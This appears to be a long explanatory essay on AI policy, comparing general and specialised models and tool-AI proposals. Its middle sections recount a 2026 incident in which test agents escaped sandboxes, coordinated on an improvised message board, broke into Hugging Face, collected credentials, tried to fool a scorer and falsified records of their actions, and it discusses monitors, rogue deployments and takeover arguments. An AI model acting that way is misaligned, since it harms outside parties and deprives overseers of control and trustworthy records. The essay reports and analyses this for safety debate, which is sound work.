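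Their dispute with Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk over whether human intelligence is general has a similar gap. Hassabis and Musk say the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can master only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both can be true, and neither shows whether a hospital should buy a general model or a specialised one.

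They also doubt that language models can carry out long tasks, because small errors accumulate. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, then

P(correct after n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and can never recover from a mistake, it gets a 100-step answer right only 37 per cent of the time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took 1 to 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. If each token had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, an attempt of 10 million tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 tries. The model fully solved about one problem in 17, so it must be able to correct many of its own errors.

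Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such an AI could learn to outdo people at human tasks and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills. It would learn mostly by self-supervision, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, so nobody has to label examples. It would probably also have a world model, a compact simulation of how a situation changes, which it could use to test a plan before acting. A robot that had learned how cloth moves could work out how to fold a shirt it had never seen.

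Their paper sets out a research direction and does not test a system of this kind. Its main evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, and they predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at proteins. GPT-6's weakness at structure prediction fits that claim. The internal model's win over RFdiffusion does not, unless it falls under their exception for general models that develop specialised parts inside. Many large models send each token through only some of their weights, but if that counts as specialisation, almost any success by a general model could be used as evidence for it.

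*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* has a more detailed plan for building the specialists. Each would be a small language model, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion weights, and would learn from a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts joined by labelled links. For example, a medical graph might record that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down drug B. Software can combine the two facts into a question about what happens when a patient takes both drugs. The answer is that drug B builds up in the body, and the graph supplies each step of the reasoning. Thousands of such questions would teach the model to connect facts as well as recall them. Because the questions come from checked facts, the model wouldn't be learning another AI's mistakes.

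To assess a new medicine, the proposal's small coordinating model might use one specialist model for biochemistry and another for law. Running only the specialist models needed would save energy, and an organisation could replace one without retraining the rest.

The Princeton University proposal uses AlphaGeometry to show what a formal language and a deduction engine can do, but general models now solve Olympiad geometry without either. The proposal also argues that general models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out exact rules. GPT-6's proteins are a partial counterexample because, although chemistry and physics have exact laws, no one can prove on paper that a protein will bind.

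Another difficulty is that the coordinating model has to understand a request well enough to divide it up, and some problems are hard because nobody knows which fields are relevant. If a question in number theory needs an idea from physics, a coordinator that sends it to the number theory specialist may never get an answer. A single model that has learned both subjects has a chance of making the connection.

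### Where each kind has the advantage

Specialised models need far less computation to run. As a rule of thumb, a neural network needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. PoET-2, a protein model from the company OpenProtein.AI, has 182 million weights, so it needs about 0.36 billion operations per token. A model that used a trillion weights would need about 2 trillion, roughly 5,500 times as many, and it might write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered. The company says in *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* that PoET-2 outperforms much larger models.

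Three hours of computing is a short time for a famous conjecture but far too long for a social media feed. Even at one second per post, a general model that scored posts one at a time would need more than 16 minutes to rank a thousand, and X's system has to do this whenever somebody opens the app.

Specialised networks are also better suited to large tables of numbers. ECMWF's weather model covers about half a million points at each of 13 heights, so temperature alone takes 6.5 million numbers for each six-hour step. A language model would have to write those numbers out as text. It could more sensibly run the weather model and explain the forecast.

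It is also easier to keep the testing of a specialised system up to date. The makers of a breast-screening program can leave it unchanged until they have a better one. A general model's developer may update it to make it better at programming, and a hospital that relies on it would then have to check again that it still reads scans properly. Maintaining a single model is convenient for the developer but can mean more work for everyone who has to verify it.

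General models have the advantage when a task involves reading, planning and writing code, or when nobody has collected the data that a specialised model would need. Further training in one field doesn't always add much. According to the anonymous site prg-sh, OpenAI's life sciences model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1 per cent on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2 per cent.

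Claim 2 therefore holds for forecasting, screening and ranking, but fails for research mathematics. How much this matters to the case for stopping depends on where society stops. A society that allowed only narrow systems would have gone without the October proofs, while one that allowed general models but not superintelligence could have had them, since the model that produced them is not known to far exceed people at nearly everything. The loss from stopping, K in the first section's inequality, is much larger under the stricter limit.

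The stricter limit would also remove one way to build narrow systems. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes how that general model reproduced published biological AI tools and carried out protein design from start to finish. These abilities could help a biologist who can't program, but also someone who wants to do harm. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biology requests switched off. The filters are on for ordinary users, whereas freely downloadable design models have no such safeguard.

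## OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident and the dispute over superintelligence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would show what the models could do. During the tests, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents were far from superintelligent, but the incident is some of the best evidence on claim 4, that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

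### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works.

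In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer supposed to be cut off from everything else. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

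Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July an agent found that it could use the service to leave messages for others, and asked for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then handed out hundreds of assignments.

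The agents also got on to the internet, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. They copied some private data and collected credentials for other systems. Most of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

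About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would reject a code unless the agent had used the intended flaw to get it. They set out to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how it worked.

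Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or shared equipment more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several motives. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer never performed. They could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

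Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents. Coordinators sometimes pressed reluctant agents to go ahead. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands. The fakes investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasons for them were about the scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

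Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email deceptive. But objections usually made little difference. One agent reasoned, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come largely from the message board's own records. The agents' motives are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, but decided the questions jointly with the investigators. It could remove confidential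 material from their report, though they say they noted every removal important to their conclusions.

### Missed warnings and the response

Agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another on an earlier board in May. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared software service. The people who dealt with the crash didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the old board, and the tests resumed.

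After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

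OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model and paused some training of models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

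Much of this looks preventable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the incident. OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so the monitors may be less effective against a new kind of misbehaviour.

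### Why a protein predictor could not do the same

When a protein is too difficult, AlphaFold produces a poor structure, usually with a low confidence score. It can't search the internet for the answer or write a program to find it. X's ranking model can't do this either, because it only outputs probabilities. A bad objective can make a system like this harmful, but it can't lead the system to break into another company's computers.

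OpenAI's agents could write and run code, which gave them a practically unlimited range of actions. They could work for days and change their plans after each result. Their general knowledge let them read a research paper and draw conclusions about how their work would be scored. They also ran in huge numbers on shared equipment, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files or probe the limits of tools, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company had also trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes this led them to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone.

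The agents' ability to act mattered more than their breadth. ExploitGym involves a single kind of task, and an AI agent trained only for hacking might have done much of what these agents did. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol could only have written text. A self-driving car is narrow and acts in the world, but it can only steer, brake and accelerate. Most narrow systems are safe from this kind of failure because their jobs don't require open-ended action, so their designers didn't give them the means to take it.

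### From agents to catastrophe

The argument that AI agents could cause a catastrophe is older than large language models. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out much of it in the 2000s. It has four steps:

1. Training can give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend.
2. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek them.
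3. AI that does AI research could produce much more capable AI, perhaps quickly.
4. A system far more capable than the people overseeing it could stop them from correcting it or switching it off.

There is good evidence for step 1. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve each task in the intended way or give up, and many tried to deceive the scorer instead. It's less clear that they had a lasting goal rather than a habit that appears when a task is impossible. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual instructions suggests that circumstances matter a lot, but the catastrophe argument depends on a goal that persists when circumstances change.

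An agent whose only aim is to prove a theorem has a better chance with a thousand computers than with one, and no chance if somebody turns it off, so Step 2 doesn't need to assume that AI has a survival instinct. In July, agents did collect passwords and access that they didn't always have a use for. They were less consistent about preserving themselves. Several agreed to end their runs early for the sake of the others, including one with a very large budget left. These agents often believed they could no longer pass their own tasks, so they had little to gain from continuing. That fits the theory, which predicts self-preservation only when it serves a goal. But the theory didn't predict that they would be willing to help strangers with unrelated tasks.

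Step 4 has the least support. Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI stopped the test runs, and nobody has yet seen an AI system that its developers could not turn off. The agents also rarely wrote about hiding from people. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded before the July incident that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge. Keeping such a group running while people try to remove it is much harder than starting it, and the July agents didn't have to show that they could do so.

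A person can believe every step is fairly likely and still think catastrophe unlikely. If somebody gives the four steps chances of 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 9 per cent. The overall risk could be higher, because people could also lose control of AI that improved slowly, without step 3. Speed matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to notice and fix a problem.

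### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most direct evidence on step 3 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

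METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

If that's right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. To double the total while computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

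rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her best guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Cotra's number depends on an assumed formula and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

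Whether progress runs away depends on a race between faster research and harder problems:

time to next advance = time for last advance × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

If the last advance took 12 months, and each new one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before but doubles the speed of research, the next will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7. In theory, an endless series of further advances would fit into three years, though in practice something such as a chip shortage would prevent this. If each advance instead took three times as much work as the one before, the next would take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress would slow even though AI was helping.

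METR's estimate covers the current pace of progress and provides much less evidence about how quickly the remaining problems get harder. The assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cotra writes that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders therefore can't check the parts of the report that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

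The public figures are uncertain too. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. A new training method like the one behind these models could speed up progress only temporarily. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

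In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on expected rather than observed progress.

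There is now evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that this acceleration will compound until it produces superintelligence. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year only if it does compound.

### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers. The project also published the scenario *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, about a wide range of professional work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates in November 2026.

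| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
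| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

The panel's event is easier to achieve than Patel's second one, because beating nine professionals in ten is a lower bar than matching the best. Yet the panel expects its event about two decades later than Patel expects his. Their different definitions therefore can't explain the gap between their dates, and their disagreement is larger than that gap.

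Timing may explain some of it. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, which Patel gives as a major reason for changing his mind. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was their biggest influence. They calculate from it that AI now speeds up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that level by November. Their forecast is therefore not independent evidence, and if METR's estimate is too high, theirs probably is too. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down.

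Recently, the people who expected fast progress have been closer to right. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. But after 18 months of fast progress, anyone who predicted it will look accurate, including people who always predict it. The panel's question also covers every occupation, so answering it depends on judging how long the last few human advantages will survive, which is a different skill from predicting next year's results.

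None of these events is quite superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though AI better than any human expert comes close. Even Erdil's 20 per cent, which covers only about the next two years, is twice the 10 per cent that the first section used to show when stopping is the better choice. A person who still opposes stopping would do better to argue that catastrophe is unlikely, or that stopping would sacrifice too much, than that superintelligence is far off.

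### AI as normal technology

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy profoundly. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

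They also doubt step 4. They argue that a very capable system need not be uncontrollable, because people can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous technology. A system that pursued its instructions in harmful ways would probably do so in minor tasks first, and companies would then not trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to keep advanced AI out of people's hands.

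Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI faster than institutions approve it. Doctors, for example, can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy one. The reply also defends the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to hinder this, because an AI company can use its newest model in its own laboratory on the day it finishes training. METR's findings strengthen this reply but don't refute the prediction about the wider economy, where a new drug still has to go through years of trials.

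The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. By OpenAI's own account, the ordinary defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have caught the agents in time. But OpenAI already had many of these defences and had not applied them to its internal tests. The caution that companies show before releasing a product did not help either, because the research model was never meant for release and did its damage during testing. Whether normal precautions are enough depends on whether competing companies apply them everywhere, including to internal work that customers never see.

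The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to focus on. The July incident is one reason to agree with him, because the agents attacked another company without being superintelligent or improving themselves. A limit that applied only to superintelligence would not have stopped them.

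## Proposals to build tools instead of general agents

Unlike AlphaFold and X's ranking model, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could run code and reach the internet. For more than a decade, people have proposed limiting AI to advice, predictions and bounded jobs, and leaving open-ended action to humans. They disagree about what makes an agent dangerous, so they would forbid different things. Holden Karnofsky thought the danger came from carrying out a plan, Eric Drexler from open-ended goals, Anthony Aguirre from a combination of three qualities, and Yoshua Bengio from the way developers train AI.

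### Karnofsky: show the plan, don't carry it out

Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out his idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute hoped to make superintelligence safe by giving it the right goal. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the formal argument for that goal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

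Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

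Karnofsky proposed leaving out only the execution, so that an AI would rank possible actions but not carry them out. He thought even a very general AI could work this way, since most software already did. Such a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but its instructions would not include getting the plan accepted, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

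Karnofsky also answered two doubts about whether such a program would stay a tool. The first was that it may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. He suggested that the tool recommend what data to collect, and that people stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved safe. The second was that a tool might take part in improving itself. He replied that this process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

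### Drexler: many bounded services

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought society could have superintelligent abilities without a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One system might interpret a client's request, another propose designs and a third test them. Some systems would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task.

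His main example is translation, a task that takes in text, produces text and then ends. A translator might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. A service in this scheme can therefore know far more than any person, as long as its goal is limited.

Drexler also separates the work of improving AI from the finished products. Better algorithms would help AI research services find still better ones, so progress could be very fast, but no single agent would rewrite itself. A translation service wouldn't contain the systems used to build AI, and its developers could test a stable version before releasing it.

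Drexler's proposal is less restrictive than Karnofsky's. It allows agents that are services with bounded tasks, such as driving a car. He expected little demand for general agents that modify themselves, because services could do everything useful that such agents could.

Drexler's report lists risks of the scheme, including helping criminals, producing addictive applications and making dangerous agents easier to build. He thought products needed careful management but basic AI research could run quickly and safely with little human guidance. The July incident suggests that work done before release can also be dangerous, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal tests.

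### Aguirre: keep three qualities apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes barring AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these qualities: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly intelligent. Systems with two of the qualities are more useful but riskier, and he wants developers and governments to manage them carefully.

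People keep some control over an AI system unless it is autonomous, general and very capable all at once. They make the decisions if it isn't autonomous, its field limits it if it isn't general, and they can outperform it if it isn't very capable. Aguirre thinks some systems short of that combination can still be dangerous, and he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can injure people but, unlike a pet tiger, isn't inherently unsafe.

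For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a number for how likely the system is to exceed its limits and a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Such proofs are practical today for short programs, and he hopes AI will make them practical for larger ones. October's machine-checked mathematics makes this hope more realistic. But a proof that the off-switch works wouldn't rule out the system persuading someone not to use it.

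Aguirre would also cap the computing power available to AI systems, with security mechanisms on the chips to help enforce the limit. Computing power is easier to measure than generality, but a fixed cap would weaken as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, after three years a system within the cap could match one that would originally have needed eight times the cap.

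All three qualities are matters of degree. OpenAI's July agents ran on general models, worked for days and found previously unknown security flaws, so they already had a good deal of each. In 2025 Aguirre thought the most advanced systems at the time were probably manageable. Someone would still have to decide how much of each is too much, which is both a legal and a technical question.

### Bengio: prediction without a stake in the outcome

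Karnofsky's tool had no reason to trick anybody because programmers would write its instructions. But developers train today's models, and a trained network can learn behavior that nobody programmed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that language models learn by imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that human evaluators like, which can teach a model to flatter. So even a chatbot that only writes text may try to influence its readers.

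Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads a team at the non-profit LawZero that is designing "Scientist AI" to avoid this. Its main part is the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

Software would first turn each source into a record of who said what, and the Predictor would learn from these records instead of raw text. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, a story in which a robot begs to stay switched on would be evidence about what its author wrote, and the Predictor would not learn to imitate the robot.

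For a hard question, another component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and combines these probabilities into an answer, so people can inspect the steps.

Under the Scientist AI design, developers may not reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, training would favour forecasts that cause the events they predict. Developers would instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They also couldn't choose between two versions by how accurate each version's forecasts were after release, but they could add those results to the data for a later training run.

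Ordinary code decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. LawZero expects this arrangement to provide a guardrail for AI agents as well. If an agent proposes to install a software update, the code asks the Predictor how likely a particular harm is with the update and without it, then calculates

excess risk = log(odds of harm if it acts) − log(odds of harm if it does nothing)

If the update raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the excess is about 2.3. The code blocks any action whose excess is above a set limit.

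Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

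Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in many connected cases. If a harmful plan needed 20 approvals and the Predictor had an independent 1 in 100 chance of wrongly giving each one, it would give all 20 once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. But the mistakes might not be independent, since a hidden goal could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a consistent pattern would itself be rare, and that nothing in training would favour it.

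The argument about C and R is plausible, but the researchers don't measure either in a working system. They state what the data-preparation software must do but don't supply a finished method. Their guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that people build around the Predictor. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposes using Scientist AI to help build even smarter AI more safely, so Bengio thinks a tool could also be a step towards superintelligence.

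### Two cases that don't depend on superintelligence

Public agencies have a more ordinary reason to prefer narrow tools, which is that these are easier to test. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing as an example. A police force can test a face-matching program on pairs of photographs whose right answers it knows. If the program wrongly matches 1 per cent of pairs from one ethnic group and 3 per cent from another, the force can see the disparity and reject the program.

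A language model's summary of a witness statement is much harder to test, because it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true. An officer can find the omission only by reading the full statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore think the usual safeguard of human review makes little sense for many uses of general models.

Relins and Birks recommend that police agencies use a narrow tool wherever one is viable. They accept that often none will be, because the data don't exist or development costs too much. In those cases, they recommend that the agency record why it needs a general model. They would count an app for summarising statements as general if it ran on a general model, even if it looked narrow to the officer using it. They would also pause the operational use of general models in policing until researchers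 have worked out how to test them on particular police tasks.

Their rule is sensible, but they make general models sound harder to test than they are. Experts could compare 500 summaries with the original statements and count the serious omissions. That would be slow, and the force would have to repeat it when the model changed, but it would provide useful evidence. Narrow tools can also be unfair, and Relins and Birks acknowledge this about earlier systems in criminal justice.

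Karnofsky would call a chatbot a tool if it only drafted reports for officers to approve, but Relins and Birks would still keep it out of police work for now. "Tool" and "narrow" are therefore different requirements, and a policy based on one may not satisfy the other.

An August 2026 essay in *Nature* called for "pro-worker" AI, a term the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson had used in 2023 for AI that makes workers' skills more valuable instead of replacing them. An example would be software that helps a nurse recognise more conditions rather than seeing patients in the nurse's place.

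Both narrow and general systems can replace workers or help them. A narrow translation program can put a translator out of work, and a general model can help an electrician trace an unfamiliar fault. Aguirre expects that stopping short of AGI would mean far fewer jobs lost outright to AI agents, but still foresees huge displacement over a period of years. A limit on general agents would be an imprecise way to protect workers, because employers could still replace them with narrow systems.

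### Could a good planner be dangerous even if people carry out its plans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Karnofsky criticised, thinks that having humans carry out an AI's plans removes much less of the danger than it seems to. In a September 2021 debate with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested an AI that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from a powerful enough search for plans. If an AI designs a deadly microscopic machine and outputs the DNA sequence needed to build it, the machine is just as deadly whether the AI sends the sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

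Ngo answered that a planner might solve hypothetical problems without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer. But he said the same planner, unmodified, would produce a plan as dangerous as an agent's if somebody described the real world to it as a hypothetical.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether dangerous abilities can be left out of an AI. Ngo thought people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, so an AI trained on mathematics and science might understand the world better than people do while being much worse at pursuing long-term goals. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. They came closest to agreement on theorem-proving, where Yudkowsky thought a superhuman system might be possible without much agency.

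AI's results in mathematics in 2026 give each of them some support. AI solved hundreds of open problems without any known attempt to gain power, as Ngo would have expected. But a general model solved them, and general models can also write code and break into computers, which fits the comparison with cars. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky's point, because companies deliberately train the same models for both mathematics and programming.

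The usual reply to Yudkowsky is to check each plan before anyone acts on it. Checking works well for a driving route, which a person can compare with a map, but badly for a DNA sequence whose effects nobody can predict. An AI guardrail could help, but a powerful search can find harmful plans that it misses. If a planner considers a million harmful plans and the guardrail misses one in 100,000, ten get through, and the planner may rank one of them first because it is so effective. Restricting the search to plans that people can understand would reduce this risk but exclude some good plans.

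A tool may also recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself one of its owner's most valuable resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, which gives the owner a reason to agree even though they can refuse.

### Gwern's prediction that agents would win

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would keep agreeing to let AI tools act on their own. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason and a technical one.

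The economic reason is that people are slow. If h is the share of a job's time that a person takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If human approval takes up half the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the job's speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. In Gwern's example of financial trading, being half as fast as a competitor can mean losing every trade. He adds that people want results more than advice, and would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent directions.

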